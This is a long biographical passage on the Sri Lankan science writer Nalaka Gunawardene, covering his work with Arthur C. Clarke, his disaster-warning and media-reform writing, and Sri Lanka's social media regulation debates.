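# Nalaka Gunawardene: Sri Lankan science writer, associate of Arthur C. Clarke and media analyst

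## Science journalism and work with Arthur C. Clarke, 1987 to 2008

Nalaka Gunawardene is a Sri Lankan science writer, journalist and media analyst. He began as a science reporter for English-language newspapers in the late 1980s, and until 2008 he also worked for Arthur C. Clarke, the British science fiction writer who had settled in Colombo. He later ran TVE Asia Pacific, a non-profit media organisation in Colombo that made and distributed video and online journalism on science and development. He has also written newspaper columns and taken part in Sri Lankan debates about media law, social media and, by 2025, artificial intelligence in newsrooms. His work is of interest mainly because he has kept to one subject: how a small multilingual country adopts new information technology, from the first personal computers to AI. Much of the record of his career comes from his own website and the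 biographical notes under his articles, though other journalists and Clarke himself confirm parts of it.

Sri Lanka's newspapers appear in Sinhala, which most of the population speaks, in Tamil, and in English, whose readers are fewer and more urban. The state controls some of them and private companies own the rest. For a long time, there were far fewer broadcasters. In *Confessions of a Digital Immigrant* (2009), an essay for the Sri Lankan citizen journalism website Groundviews, Gunawardene recalled growing up with newspapers and a single state-owned radio station. He was about 13 when television broadcasts began in April 1979, and 20 when he first used a personal computer. He wrote in Himal Southasian's *Journeys of a digital immigrant* (2013) that the country had imported its first computer, a mainframe for the state engineering corporation, only in 1967. In *Arthur C Clarke embarks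 on his Final Odyssey* (2008), he counted over 16 terrestrial television channels and more than two dozen FM radio stations by the time of Clarke's funeral in March 2008.

### Reporting on science in English

The earliest date given for Gunawardene's career is 1986. According to a 2007 biography reproduced in SourceWatch's *Nalaka Gunawardene*, he covered science, technology and development for the English-language press from that year until 1992. Business Today's *Mind Journeys With Arthur C Clarke*, an article on a book he published in December 2012, mentions pieces from Sri Lankan newspapers over the previous 25 years, which suggests a start in about 1987. Either date puts him in newspapers at around the time he joined Clarke.

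In *Sir Arthur C Clarke*, a long tribute for the magazine Business Today, Gunawardene recalled that as Science Editor of The Island, a national daily, in the early 1990s, he ran a series on energy sources that could replace imported petroleum. Clarke wrote the opening article, in which he named solar, wind and biomass as proven options. He also spoke in favour of ocean thermal energy conversion, which generates electricity from the temperature difference between deep and shallow sea water. By his own dates, Gunawardene had already been assisting Clarke for several years when he published the article.

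Gunawardene writes in his website profile that he also worked in these years as a news reporter, feature writer, radio and television host, and commissioning editor of documentaries. Elsewhere he adds "TV quizmaster". He was also a foreign correspondent, covering Sri Lanka and the Maldives for specialist publications in Hong Kong, India, Japan and the UK, but he doesn't name the publications or give the years. He describes his method as explaining the science in non-technical language, admitting the social and political complications, and getting people to discuss what should be done.

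Accounts of his awards differ slightly. *Contributing authors*, a list from the publisher Southbound, records that he twice won Science Writer of the Year, an annual award of the Sri Lanka Association for the Advancement of Science. The biography on SourceWatch mentions three national awards for excellence without naming them, and appears to date all three between 1986 and 1992. The accounts can both be true if another body gave the third award. The same biography puts his output by 2007 at more than 2,500 articles, syndicated features, columns and scripts, along with four books.

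Tambiaiah Sabaratnam, a science journalist of an older generation, worked in the field before Gunawardene. When Sabaratnam died in March 2011, NASW (2011), the US association of science writers, pointed its members to Gunawardene's essay about him.

### Working for Clarke

Clarke wrote around 100 books and co-wrote the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* with its director, Stanley Kubrick. Engineers know him for an October 1945 paper on communications satellites. Gunawardene explained the reasoning behind it in *Sir Arthur C Clarke*, an article for the Sri Lankan science magazine Vidurava. The higher a satellite flies, the longer it takes to circle the Earth. At about 42,000 km from the Earth's centre, one orbit takes 24 hours, the same as the Earth's rotation. A satellite at that distance above the equator therefore appears to stay over one spot, and three of them can cover the world. Clarke never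 patented the idea and earned nothing from it.

Clarke moved to Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, in 1956. ABC News' *Science Fiction Writer Arthur C. Clarke Dies at Age of 90* (2008) gives diving as the reason. He stayed until his death on 19 March 2008. He kept his British citizenship, held official Resident Guest status from 1975, and was chancellor of the technical University of Moratuwa from 1979 to 2002.

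Gunawardene first walked into Clarke's office as a schoolboy with a homework assignment on whales and dolphins, according to Daniel (2015), in *Nalaka Gunawardene and Kavan Ratnatunga*. Daniel, who visited the house with him, described him as Clarke's "executive officer for over two decades". Other sources give different titles. A note to his Vidurava article lists him as "research assistant and media coordinator" from 1987 to 2008. In *Living in the Global Glass House*, Gunawardene used "research assistant and occasional co-author" for the same years. Business Today has "research associate", and the AFP report of Clarke's death, in Lanka Business Online's *Arthur C. Clarke to have secular funeral* (2008), calls him Clarke's secretary. *Arthur C Clarke foretold many current advances in communication*, his tribute in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, ends by describing him as Clarke's spokesman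 "in the past decade". In *Arthur C Clarke tribute*, Gunawardene was proud of the sign-off on his editorial for SciDev.Net, a London-based website on science and development, where he was described as having been mentored by Clarke and having worked with him for 20 years.

"Research assistant" is thus his own usual title, and the starting year of 1987 seems to rest on his word. The outside evidence concerns the work itself, and it is decent. An essay by Clarke (2005), in *Keep one eye on the sky and one on the sea*, on the Indian Ocean tsunami and the danger of asteroid impacts, closes with Clarke's thanks to Gunawardene for support in writing it. The Sunday Times in Colombo quoted him as Clarke's spokesman at the funeral. Ranatunga, a friend, remembered that in 1999 Gunawardene "was helping Sir Arthur with his work" and arranged for him and his grandson to meet the author. (That memoir appeared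 on a blog Gunawardene curated, so it is weaker confirmation than the other two.)

According to the note under the Business Today tribute, Gunawardene pursued his own interests as a science writer and broadcaster over the same 21 years, while researching several of Clarke's books and handling his relations with the media, scientists and universities. In *Thor, Superman and Arthur C Clarke’s Third Law*, Gunawardene wrote that he helped with the lightly revised 1999 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke's 1962 book on the limits of technology. One change was to use "(s)he" for the "distinguished but elderly scientist" of Clarke's First Law, who is very probably wrong when calling something impossible. In early February 2008 the two worked on the text of a greeting for a UNESCO meeting in Paris, which Clarke recorded in audio because a back injury had confined him to bed. Gunawardene added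 that he had worked with Clarke on other greetings and essays in the same way for many years.

Gunawardene also interviewed Clarke, his employer, for publication. In December 1997 he wrote up Clarke's vision of Sri Lanka in 2048, the centenary of its independence, for the Sunday Observer. In December 2003, before a United Nations summit on the information society, he asked Clarke whether humanity would survive the flood of information. Clarke had no doubt that it would, and suggested that worried people imagine their ancestors facing the printing press and the prospect of a thousand books. The interviews are useful records of Clarke's opinions, but they are unlikely to include hard questions because Gunawardene was his aide.

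The press work peaked after Clarke's death. Gunawardene wrote that reporters chased him "like a pack of newshounds day and night". Clarke had asked for a funeral without religious rites or government involvement, and his family declined the offer of a state funeral. The government instead asked broadcasters for a minute's silence, which they observed. During those days Gunawardene (2008), in *Arthur C Clarke*, rewrote a 2002 feature for the Gemini news service into a 900-word essay on Clarke's campaign against nuclear weapons. Newspapers in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, and nuclear-armed India and Pakistan ran it within nine days.

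### Clarke as a public intellectual

Gunawardene's tribute in Business Today is about Clarke's part in Sri Lankan public life, while most obituaries focused on satellites and *2001*. Gunawardene argues that Clarke was a "courageous and relentless public intellectual" who could have lived quietly in a wealthy district of Colombo but chose not to.

Clarke often took up very local causes, writing letters to newspapers about garbage dumps, stray dogs and road safety. After post-polio syndrome put him in a wheelchair, he campaigned for ramps in public buildings, refused invitations to venues without access, and proposed that every new architect spend a day in a wheelchair. For decades he pressed the authorities to enforce the laws against coral mining, which destroys the reefs that shelter the coast. In a 1984 interview, during the separatist war, he asked readers whether the terrorists who wanted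 to divide the country were a greater danger than the miners who were "literally destroying it".

Clarke was more cautious about technology than his reputation suggests. Gunawardene quoted Clarke's foreword to a 2004 United Nations report, which argued that schools need sound buildings and enough teachers before they need computers. Clarke wanted attention to move "from the geeks to the meek", meaning from inventing devices to using them for poor people. He also expected citizens to gather information on budgets and corruption through the internet and use it to keep pressure on governments between elections. Gunawardene said in 2008 that this might sound far-fetched in a country with no legal right to information.

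The clearest of Clarke's achievements in the tribute is solar power. Gunawardene credited Clarke's advocacy with having "spawned and sustained" the local solar industry for a quarter of a century, during which more than 75,000 households, mostly rural, got electricity without drawing on the national grid. He offered no evidence of how much of this was due to Clarke, and earlier in the same article he granted that how much Sri Lanka gained from Clarke's advice "needs separate assessment". Daniel describes another possible achievement, Clarke's lobbying of politicians for what became the island's first marine reserve, at Hikkaduwa. Clarke admitted that coral mining continued.

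Clarke failed to weaken Sri Lankans' belief in astrology. A lifelong stargazer, he repeatedly asked astrologers to explain the basis of their claims, but according to Gunawardene they avoided the challenge. In later years he joked instead that he did not believe in astrology but was a Sagittarius, "and we're very sceptical". After half a century of his efforts, the belief was unchanged, in politics and business as much as in private life. Even the government's technical institute named after him, incorporated in 1984 with Clarke as patron, commissioned new buildings at astrologically chosen "auspicious times". Times Higher Education's *The cosmic godfather* reports his fear that the institute would become bureaucratised and politicised.

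In April 2006 the government moved Sri Lanka's clocks from six hours ahead of Greenwich to five and a half. Gunawardene blamed pressure from astrologers, nationalists and Buddhist monks. Clarke objected to the change, and commentators in the state media asked what business a science fiction writer had questioning public policy. Gunawardene counted only a handful of professionals who joined the debate. When he wrote about it for SciDev.Net, the editors introduced him as a man looking for "a cheap cloning kit" to mass-produce public intellectuals. His account is partisan, and there was an ordinary case for the change, since the new time matched India's and was close to solar time in Sri Lanka. His complaint about the silence of scientists holds up better, because it does not depend on which time was right.

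Gunawardene wrote that Clarke "never hesitated to enter a fray", but Daniel found him far more guarded about politics. She wrote that he kept his views out of the news through the violence of the 1980s, which included anti-Tamil riots and an armed revolt. Gunawardene's own material partly supports her account. He quoted Clarke saying in 1997 that "a guest must be careful about what he says of the host", and the appeals for peace that he listed, from 1998, 2004 and 2007, are general. Clarke seems to have argued freely about reefs, energy and superstition but been careful about the war. Even small remarks could go wrong. In 1996 he repeated an old joke that cricket was the slowest form of animal life, and a Reuters reporter heard "lowest". His correction went out the day before Sri Lanka won the World Cup.

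Gunawardene clearly admired Clarke. "He guarded against becoming a cynic all his life," he told the Sunday Observer (2009) a year after Clarke's funeral. His tributes are best read as a close colleague's testimony, stronger on what Clarke said and did than on the effects.

### Clarke's ideas after 2008

Gunawardene continued to draw on Clarke's ideas after the author's death. In December 2010, as WikiLeaks was releasing American diplomatic cables, he wrote Clarke a 2,250-word open letter. Global Voices' *Sri Lanka* (2010) linked to it on Groundviews on 20 December, and Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, published it on 29 January 2011. Clarke had believed that technology would do more than politics to settle the struggle over freedom of information. Gunawardene considered what living in the resulting "global glass house" means for governments, companies and individuals. Facebook then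 had more than 500 million members, and he asked whether so much power was safe with a few very rich people in their twenties, and how the company would protect the privacy of users who disclosed so much.

He also wrote about Clarke's ideas in Sinhala, which gave him a much larger readership than his early newspapers had. The 2012 book *Arthur C Clarke Chintana Charika* ("Mind Journeys with Arthur C Clarke") contains 280 pages of articles, columns and interviews. He insisted that he had distilled the ideas into simple Sinhala, not translated them. *Into the Comet* (Gunawardene, 2014) reported on plans to turn a Clarke short story into the first Sinhala science fiction film. That year a collection of rationalist essays included his summary of Clarke's lifelong hostility to organised religion. Gunawardene wrote in Sinhala that even educated people became needlessly emotional about the subject,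 and that he was passing on only Clarke's opinions, not his own. He later curated *Exploring Clarke Legacy*, a blog that publishes forgotten pieces by Clarke and memories from guests.

Machine intelligence comes up several times in this writing. Gunawardene reported in his Down To Earth tribute that Clarke believed search engines could speed up the quest for artificial intelligence. Clarke had written in 2005 that if satellites were part of humankind's nervous system, Google must provide part of its brain. He wondered whether the result would be HAL, the murderous computer of *2001*, or something more benign. The 2012 book has essays on the same theme. Gunawardene gave his own view in a quiz column of March 2011, a few weeks after an IBM supercomputer had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy*. He thought a real HAL was proving much harder to build than a machine that wins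 at chess or quizzes, because intuition and a sense of humour were still beyond the most advanced systems. But he wrote that the prospect of computers outsmarting people was becoming more real every year. The *Jeopardy* result bothered him, a quiz enthusiast who had never learnt the rules of chess, more than the defeat of the world chess champion in 1997.

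## Television, newspaper columns and online writing, 1996 to 2017

Gunawardene moved into television while he was still assisting Clarke. After 1992 he worked in communications for several international organisations, including the Asia Foundation and the conservation body IUCN. In 1996 he co-founded TVE Asia Pacific, according to the author note to *Bridging the Long ‘Last Mile’* (2007), his chapter in a book on disasters. Sources differ on when he ran it. His website profile gives 2003 to 2010, while an online encyclopedia entry has him as director from 2002 and SourceWatch has him in charge from 1996. A United Nations author page still lists him as director alongside a 2012 article. He may have led the organisation before he had the title, and the UN may have used an old note.

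TVE Asia Pacific had an international board and worked across Asia and the South Pacific. It had no channel of its own, so it supplied its films to over three dozen channels and networks, as Gunawardene wrote on his blog. This was development communication, the use of media to inform public discussion and decisions about issues such as health, disasters and the environment. The organisation also trained journalists. His post *The ‘Rural Romance’ lives on in the ICT Age* mentions two regional workshops in 2003 and 2004 for television reporters covering sustainability. By March 2007 the organisation had a YouTube channel, which he welcomed in *Ratomate’s best cup of tea* (2007) because viewers could reply.

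Its best-documented production is *Children of Tsunami*, about young survivors of the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. TVE Asia Pacific commissioned local film-makers in India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Thailand to visit the same families every month for most of 2005 and ask what had become of the donations. Gunawardene was one of two executive producers. According to the credits in his 2009 blog post *Children of Tsunami*, the film ran for 24 minutes, was co-produced with Channel News Asia in Singapore and was broadcast across Asia on the first anniversary of the tsunami. APC, an international network that promotes the internet for social causes, reports that 17 Asian broadcasters carried it in English. When one Indian family had nothing to eat, the crew brought food and took the dehydrated father to hospital.

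### A "copyrights free zone"

The tsunami also led him to propose that broadcasters give up copyright in all television, video and online content on poverty and development until at least 2015, the UN's deadline for halving extreme poverty. In a June 2006 essay, summarised in The Communication Initiative's *Poverty as a Copyrights Free Zone?*, he pointed out that coverage of the disaster had helped raise over US$13 billion. He wanted broadcasters to treat poverty with the same urgency and suggested giving up copyright as a first step.

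Part of his reasoning was that channels waste documentaries. They show most of them a few times and then lock them in an archive, although in his experience a film often does more good in a classroom than on air. In a magazine article published by the United Nations (2012), he gave the example of Neil Curry, who had made a prize-winning film about woodland in Botswana. Curry wanted one DVD of the film to use in the place where he had shot it. The BBC unit that owned the copyright passed the request around for two years until he gave up.

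Gunawardene (2007) also argued that donors finance many development films with taxpayers' money, so a film-maker who takes sole copyright defeats the purpose of the grant. TVE Asia Pacific shared rights equally with its film-makers, so either side could distribute the work without asking the other. It let broadcasters, schools and civil society groups use its international programmes free of charge.

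The argument about public money is the stronger of the two, but it doesn't cover commercial broadcasters that paid for their own footage, and those companies had the big archives. Gunawardene (2007) reported a mixed reaction when he put the idea to a broadcasters' conference in Kuala Lumpur. Five years later he admitted in the UN article that many managers agreed with him in private while the industry carried on as before. He named a few exceptions, such as Al Jazeera, which began giving away selected news footage in 2009. By then he was looking for a "middle ground" between commerce and free access, and conceded that there was no simple answer to who pays. One of his models was SciDev.Net, which could publish free of charge because five governments supplied much of its budget of US$1.85 million. He disclosed that he was a trustee of SciDev.Net, a post he still held in December 2014.

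### Columns and the blog

From 2010 he worked as an independent consultant. The clients he lists include UN agencies, the World Bank and LIRNEasia, a Colombo think tank on communications policy. He also returned to newspapers, starting a weekly Sinhala column in Ravaya in February 2011, *Sivumansala Kolugetaya* (roughly "the lad at the crossroads"). Gunawardene says it won him a Vidyodaya literary award as best columnist of 2012. His English column, *When Worlds Collide*, ran in the Sunday edition of Ceylon Today from 2012 to 2014. According to his profile, he wrote for three newspapers between 2011 and 2020, but it links only to these two columns.

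He often covered the same subject in English and Sinhala, writing the Sinhala version afresh. In a typical Ravaya column, from November 2015, he explained that the 2012 census had classed only 18.2% of Sri Lankans as urban because it left out everyone living under one type of local council, however built-up the area. He cited a minister's estimate of 48%. His blog collected his columns and the slides and recordings of his talks, while Groundviews published his longer essays. Readers argued with him on both sites.

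### Disaster warnings and the "last mile"

In *A long ‘last mile’* (2005), written for SciDev.Net a year after the tsunami, Gunawardene attacked the claim that it had taken governments by surprise. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, a US government facility in Hawaii, had issued a warning about an hour after the earthquake. That was too late for Indonesia but, he argued, early enough for Sri Lanka, India and Thailand. In Sri Lanka, where the government was on holiday, nobody acted on it. The waves then took nearly four hours to work their way around the island, so even a prompt report from the east coast could have saved people elsewhere. (He was not consistent about this. On the tenth anniversary Gunawardene (2014) wrote that the tsunami "caught Indian Ocean countries by surprise", the very claim he had called a myth.)

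The "last mile" is the gap between the officials who know of a danger and the people on the beach. Gunawardene wrote that even the most advanced detection system does "half the job", because it alerts only governments. At first he wanted radio and television to warn the public, but by 2007 he had noted that they can't reach people whose sets are switched off.

Gunawardene wrote a chapter for *Communicating Disasters* (2007), a resource book he edited with the journalist Frederick Noronha. The chapter describes a trial warning system in 32 Sri Lankan coastal villages, run by LIRNEasia with Sarvodaya, the country's largest development organisation. Staff at a central hub watched for official warnings around the clock. They passed each one to a "first responder" chosen by the village, who raised the alarm by whatever means the villagers preferred, from runners to temple bells. Gunawardene compared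 this to a relay race, in which speed and accuracy matter at every handover.

The same chapter describes an Indonesian case in which one handover failed. In July 2006 the Hawaii centre issued a warning 17 minutes after an earthquake off Java, and the email reached Jakarta two minutes later. The waves struck 37 minutes after the quake, which left officials about 18 minutes to alert the coast. They had no proper way of doing so, and nearly 600 people died.

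The Sri Lankan researchers tested five devices in eight combinations during drills. The best combination was a telephone and a satellite radio that the hub could switch on remotely. They recommended that every village have at least two separate channels. TVE Asia Pacific was a partner in the project, so the chapter is partly an insider's report.

Detection improved greatly over the next decade. The Hawaii centre cut its average time to issue a warning from 18 minutes in 2004 to seven in 2014. In a December 2015 talk, *Crying Wolf in the Global Village*, Gunawardene put the investment in Indian Ocean equipment at over US$400 million, but said that poor local infrastructure and slow national decisions still limited its value. After the floods of May 2017, technical agencies were again asking for costly equipment. He answered in *In Sri Lanka, never say ‘never again’?* (2017) that public safety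 depends on informed communities and efficient local government, as in the Philippines. He also wanted every ministry, including those for roads and power, to plan for a changing climate.

His best evidence comes from India. In October 2014 the authorities evacuated over half a million people before Cyclone Hudhud, and fewer than 50 died. A cyclone in the same area had killed 10,000 in 1999. Forecasting had also improved by 2014, so governance cannot explain the whole difference. In *Governance, Institutions and People within the Interface of a Tsunami Early Warning*, Sakalasuriya, Haigh and colleagues (2020) studied the stage he was worried about, between the arrival of tsunami data and the order to evacuate, and how politics and culture affect it in Sri Lanka and Indonesia. The problem has not gone away. Cyclone Ditwah devastated Sri Lanka in November 2025, 20 years after the country passed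 a law meant to shift it towards prevention, according to Daily FT's *From proactive risk reduction to reactive crisis*.

### The alert of April 2012

On 11 April 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 8.6 struck off Sumatra at 14:08 Sri Lankan time. The Hawaii centre issued its first bulletin six minutes later, according to Gunawardene's (2012) *When Worlds Collide* column about the day. In Sri Lanka coastal buses and trains stopped, the electricity went off and public offices closed abruptly. The Department of Meteorology, the official warning body, gave telephone interviews to radio and television stations but did not use its own website or social media. Journalists and activists filled the gap on Twitter with reports from the ground and from the news agencies.

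Rohan Samarajiva, the head of LIRNEasia, was one of the people posting, and he kept repeating that only a "watch" was in force, meaning that people should stay alert and do nothing yet. Forty minutes after the earthquake, he published projected arrival times for the coast in case a wave came, but no destructive wave did.

Gunawardene concluded that when governments are slow to speak with authority, other voices take over, some of them speculative or "mischievously false". He was just as worried about false alarms. In *Public Trust in Times of Crisis*, a post about his Groundviews essay on the alert, he asked whether the evacuation had been justified and warned that people stop cooperating after too many mistakes. In a joint article of February 2013, Samarajiva and Gunawardene gave the example of Bangladesh in 2007, where a false tsunami alert eroded trust, many people ignored a cyclone warning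 two months later, and more than 1,000 died.

The April episode is good evidence of official confusion but weaker evidence of rumour. In his 2014 account Gunawardene identified no false reports from that afternoon, and Samarajiva, an unofficial voice, seems to have been calmer than the authorities. The two men's accounts also aren't fully independent. In a comment under LIRNEasia's *Tsunami risk reduction in the age of Twitter* (2012), Gunawardene thanked the think tank for the initial analysis behind his own article.

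### Kidney disease and "mass media failure"

Four months later he made much the same complaint about the Ministry of Health. Since the early 1990s, doctors in Sri Lanka's Dry Zone, the centre of its rice farming, had been seeing kidney failure in patients who had neither diabetes nor high blood pressure, the usual causes. Most were male farmers aged 30 to 60. The disease, called chronic kidney disease of unknown aetiology (unknown cause), or CKDu, shows no symptoms until the damage is advanced, when only dialysis or a transplant will help. The ministry had completed a million-dollar study with support from the World Health Organization (WHO) but had not released it. In his column of 26 August, Gunawardene (2012) asked why and warned that the delay would encourage conspiracy theories.

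*Kidney Disease Needs 'Heart and Mind' solutions*, Gunawardene's 2015 column for the business magazine Echelon, summarised what was known. Researchers had proposed about a dozen causes but proved none. These included fluoride or other minerals in well water, toxins from bacteria, pesticide residues, cadmium, arsenic, illicit liquor and some herbal medicines. A cause was hard to prove because far more people were exposed to these things than fell ill, and the disease occurred only in certain areas. The ministry's study, finally published in 2013, suggested that several factors acted together, including long exposure to low levels of cadmium and pesticides, and genetic susceptibility. Even this explanation was disputed. The toxicologist Agneta Åkesson, who had reviewed notes of the WHO's meetings on the research for the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, said in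 2012 that "you cannot conclude anything".

Because the cause of the disease was uncertain, he separated some questions that activists tended to treat as one. In *Homicide by Pesticides* (2013) he called pesticides one of several hypotheses. He pressed for clean drinking water, treatment, and support for families who had lost their main earner, without waiting for the cause to be established. He also wanted tighter regulation of farm chemicals whether or not they caused the disease. In *Going upstream for lasting kidney disease remedies* he criticised a 90% state subsidy on fertiliser that gave farmers no reason to use less.

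This is why he opposed the government's ban on the weedkiller glyphosate in mid-2015. He wrote that the government had "sided with an unproven hypothesis", and cited the National Academy of Sciences, which knew of no evidence that glyphosate caused the disease. The academy's president added that farmers in several unaffected districts used just as much glyphosate, and tea growers far more. That is a good argument against glyphosate as the sole cause, but a weaker one against glyphosate in combination with something local, such as hard water. Some doctors were much more confident than Gunawardene that farm chemicals in general were to blame. Jayasinghe proposed naming the disease after them in *Chronic Kidney Disease of Unknown Etiology Should Be Renamed Chronic Agrochemical Nephropathy* (2014). A supporter of the ban could also have replied that the WHO recommended limiting exposure before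 the research was complete.

His criticism of journalists began with a talk to Asian science academies in October 2012. He said that healthy media should filter falsehood from public discussion as healthy kidneys filter waste from the blood. In *Mass Kidney Failure & Mass Media Failure* (2012) he accused some reporters of having become "amplifiers of extreme activist positions". He did not object to advocacy journalism, in which reporters openly take a position on a matter such as health, as long as they still checked facts and consulted the other side.

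The fullest version is a Ravaya column that he reproduced in *Public perceptions of pesticides & how they influence policy*. He wrote that city newsrooms had ignored the disease for years, then covered it with alarming headlines and relied on a few favoured sources. In one of his examples, from August 2012, activists gave the media a three-page paper that they described as an internal WHO report. It had no letterhead or contact details, but some outlets printed it in full without checking it. Some also accused scientists who disagreed of serving the pesticide companies. He partly blamed the ministry for holding back its study.

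These are a practitioner's observations. He did not count articles or compare newspapers, so they show that bad coverage existed but not how common it was. His own record has flaws as well. The Echelon column names several scientists who doubted the activists and not one who supported the ban. In 2013 he reported a leading specialist's estimate that only 16% of kidney patients in Anuradhapura, the worst-affected district, had CKDu. In an article of December 2016 he put the share at about 70% and did not explain the change, which is awkward for a writer whose complaint was partly about careless numbers. (The WHO is also among the consultancy clients in his profile, though he gives no dates.)

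His complaint about official secrecy was better founded. He reported in *Sri Lanka’s RTI Law* (2017) that when the Right to Information law took effect in February 2017, the Ministry of Health refused to accept a request for the number of people with chronic kidney disease.

Scientists have still not settled the cause. In 2023 Duke-NUS's *Hunting for the culprit behind the rise in kidney disease* described how researchers tested hundreds of Sri Lankan wells and found many compounds toxic to the kidneys. They suspect that the natural hardness of the water makes some of these chemicals last longer, which might explain why the disease occurs only in certain places. The main rival theory is that farmers damage their kidneys by working in extreme heat without drinking enough. Similar clusters occur in Central America, and LSHTM's *Getting to the cause of Chronic Kidney Disease of unknown cause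 (CKDu)* describes how researchers in Britain, India, Nicaragua, Sri Lanka and other countries are working together to find the cause.

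## Media reform, social media and the Online Safety Act, 2015 to 2026

Gunawardene's columns on kidney disease had blamed careless reporters and secretive officials. He got a chance to address both problems after January 2015, when voters removed President Mahinda Rajapaksa and the winning coalition promised good governance. In the blog posts collected with *Avoiding ‘Cyber Nanny State’* (2018), he recalls telling the German branch of Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, in November 2017 that journalists could now criticise political leaders without fear of the "white vans" notorious for abductions. He described media freedom as a glass less than half full, but said that before 2015 there had not even been a glass. By the time he spoke, Sri Lanka had risen from 165th to 141st of 180 countries in the organisation's index.

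### "Rebuilding Public Trust"

His largest reform project was *Rebuilding Public Trust*, an assessment of Sri Lanka's media industry and profession published on 3 May 2016. Gunawardene (2017) says in *Sri Lanka State of the Media Report’s Tamil version released in Jaffna* that he was its overall editor. Journalists, owners, managers, academics and officials took part in 14 months of consultation, which produced 101 recommendations on laws, government policy, the industry's conduct and the teaching of journalism. Because the work was collective, it is hard to say which recommendations were his.

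The diagnosis was partly economic. Old business models no longer brought in enough money, and some outlets had turned to gossip and sensation. Low wages left journalists open to pressure from powerful people with an interest in the coverage. Some editors still produced professional work, but partisan and ethnically divisive material overshadowed it. Younger people were moving to websites and social media.

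The Tamil edition appeared in January 2017 in Jaffna, the main city of the north. At the launch Gunawardene said that the government had welcomed the recommendations addressed to it and had begun reviewing laws. Media owners and editors had not responded. Their lack of response was a poor result after more than a year of consulting the industry. It was also serious, because a government can't force newsrooms to improve their journalism without threatening their freedom.

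In September 2016 Gunawardene joined a five-member panel guiding 20 reporters from Sinhala, Tamil and English outlets, who received grants to cover poverty in depth. The Centre for Poverty Analysis, a Colombo think tank, ran the scheme with UNESCO and required each reporter's outlet to carry the story. Gunawardene complained that the media usually covered only street children, beggars and government assistance, and concentrated on villages although many poor people now live in towns. He also called for independent fact-checking.

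From 2017 to 2020 he worked for International Media Support, a Danish organisation that had co-published *Rebuilding Public Trust*. The organisation published an audience survey, *Consuming News in Turbulent Times*, in 2021.

### The right to information

Parliament made access to information a constitutional right in 2015 and passed the Right to Information (RTI) Act in June 2016 with the support of every party. Gunawardene had pointed out in 2008 that Sri Lanka lacked such a law, and he now trained people to use it. He disclosed under an April 2018 newspaper article that he worked with both the government and civil society groups.

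He thought of RTI in terms of supply and demand. The constitutional change, the Act and the retraining of officials were the supply. Demand had to come from citizens, because the government acts under this law only when someone asks a question. People therefore had to know about the right and see it as a way to solve their own problems, such as a missing relative or a land dispute. He made this case on television in September 2016 with Ranga Kalansooriya, then head of the government's information department, who had also worked on *Rebuilding Public Trust*.

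In the April 2018 article, Gunawardene called the first year's results mixed. Citizens had filed just over 400 appeals with the independent RTI Commission, which had ordered disclosure in a clear majority of the cases it had heard. One reporter on a Sinhala daily had made more than 40 requests and succeeded with about 70% of them. In the north, a youth group was using the law to ask about private land that the military had occupied during and after the war.

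The 400 appeals are hard to interpret because the article does not give the total number of requests. They could mean that most officials cooperated, or that most people gave up after the first refusal. He acknowledged that nobody had yet done a large survey of public awareness.

### The social media block of March 2018

The government that passed the RTI Act also blocked social media. On 7 March 2018, during violence against Muslims in the Eastern and Central Provinces, the telecommunications regulator ordered operators to block several services for three days, but the block lasted until 15 March. Facebook and Instagram were unavailable, while WhatsApp and Viber carried only text. The authorities also briefly cut off all internet access in Kandy district, where they said rioters were using messaging services to coordinate attacks on Muslim property. The state had shut down telephones in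 the north and east during the last years of the war, but according to Gunawardene it had never before blocked a social media or messaging platform.

He opposed the block from the start and urged the authorities to "Police the streets, not the web!" He argued that in an emergency people urgently need reliable news and want to know whether their relatives are safe. He also argued that the block would mostly affect average users, because many of those spreading hatred knew how to get around it with proxy servers. The country already had a law against incitement, but the authorities had not enforced it. The ICCPR Act of 2007, named after the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, prohibits advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

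He acknowledged that a few political and religious extremist groups had systematically "weaponised" social media. At a conference in Bonn that June, he said that hate speech and false news were decades older than the web, but that digital tools had "turbo-charged" them.

His strongest argument is that blocking harms ordinary users. His claim that blocking defeats itself is less certain, because a block that organisers can get around may still reduce the number of people they reach, and he cited no figures on proxy use or on the course of the violence. His faith in the existing hate-speech law, which helps only if the police apply it fairly, looks worse in hindsight. He had called the 2007 Act fully compliant with international human rights standards, but by early 2024 Wijedasa's report for The Sunday Times, *Amendments to Online Safety Act in progress, experts weigh in*, described alarm over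 that Act's "weaponisation".

### The "cyber nanny state"

Gunawardene gave his fullest answer to the calls for regulation in October 2018, in a keynote speech at the National IT Conference in Colombo. About a third of Sri Lanka's 21 million people were then using social media. He argued that the executive and the defence establishment should not decide on their own how to regulate it, as they had in March. Some religious groups were already asking for regulation, as was the military, which had reportedly called misinformation directed at it a national security concern. He feared that rules against hate speech would soon extend to political criticism and minority opinion. He considered social media the last place where citizens could discuss public affairs in a country whose mainstream media had been "captured by political and business interests".

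He proposed self-regulation instead, in which users and the platforms' administrators would agree on standards in advance and work together to find and remove content that violated them. He conceded that this was "fraught with practical difficulties", because platforms have to deal with hundreds of languages and tens of millions of new items a day. In an interview with a Sinhala newspaper that March, he had explained that hate speech in Sinhala sometimes got past Facebook's reviewers. Moderation was therefore weak in the majority's language, in which incitement against Muslims was especially dangerous.

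He also admitted that nobody had measured the benefits of social media to Sri Lanka, so his judgement in the speech that they were large was an impression.

Gunawardene took his principles from David Kaye, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. Kaye had warned governments in June 2018 not to criminalise online criticism of the state or religion. He was also worried about laws that make companies decide what is illegal, under threat of heavy fines and without court oversight. Gunawardene accepted "reasonable and proportionate limits" on free expression and wanted a public debate about where they should lie. But he ended by warning that Sri Lanka had suffered for decades from a nanny state and did not need a "cyber nanny state" as well.

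### The Online Safety Act

Five years later the government of President Ranil Wickremesinghe chose state regulation. The Government of Sri Lanka's *Online Safety* bill (2023) proposed a five-member commission, appointed by the President, whose members would have experience in fields such as information technology, law, journalism and management. Serving members of Parliament, provincial councils and local councils could not join it.

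Gunawardene compared the proposed commission to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The comparison was exaggerated, since Orwell's ministry also forges the historical record, but it expressed the main objection, that the President's appointees would rule on what was false.

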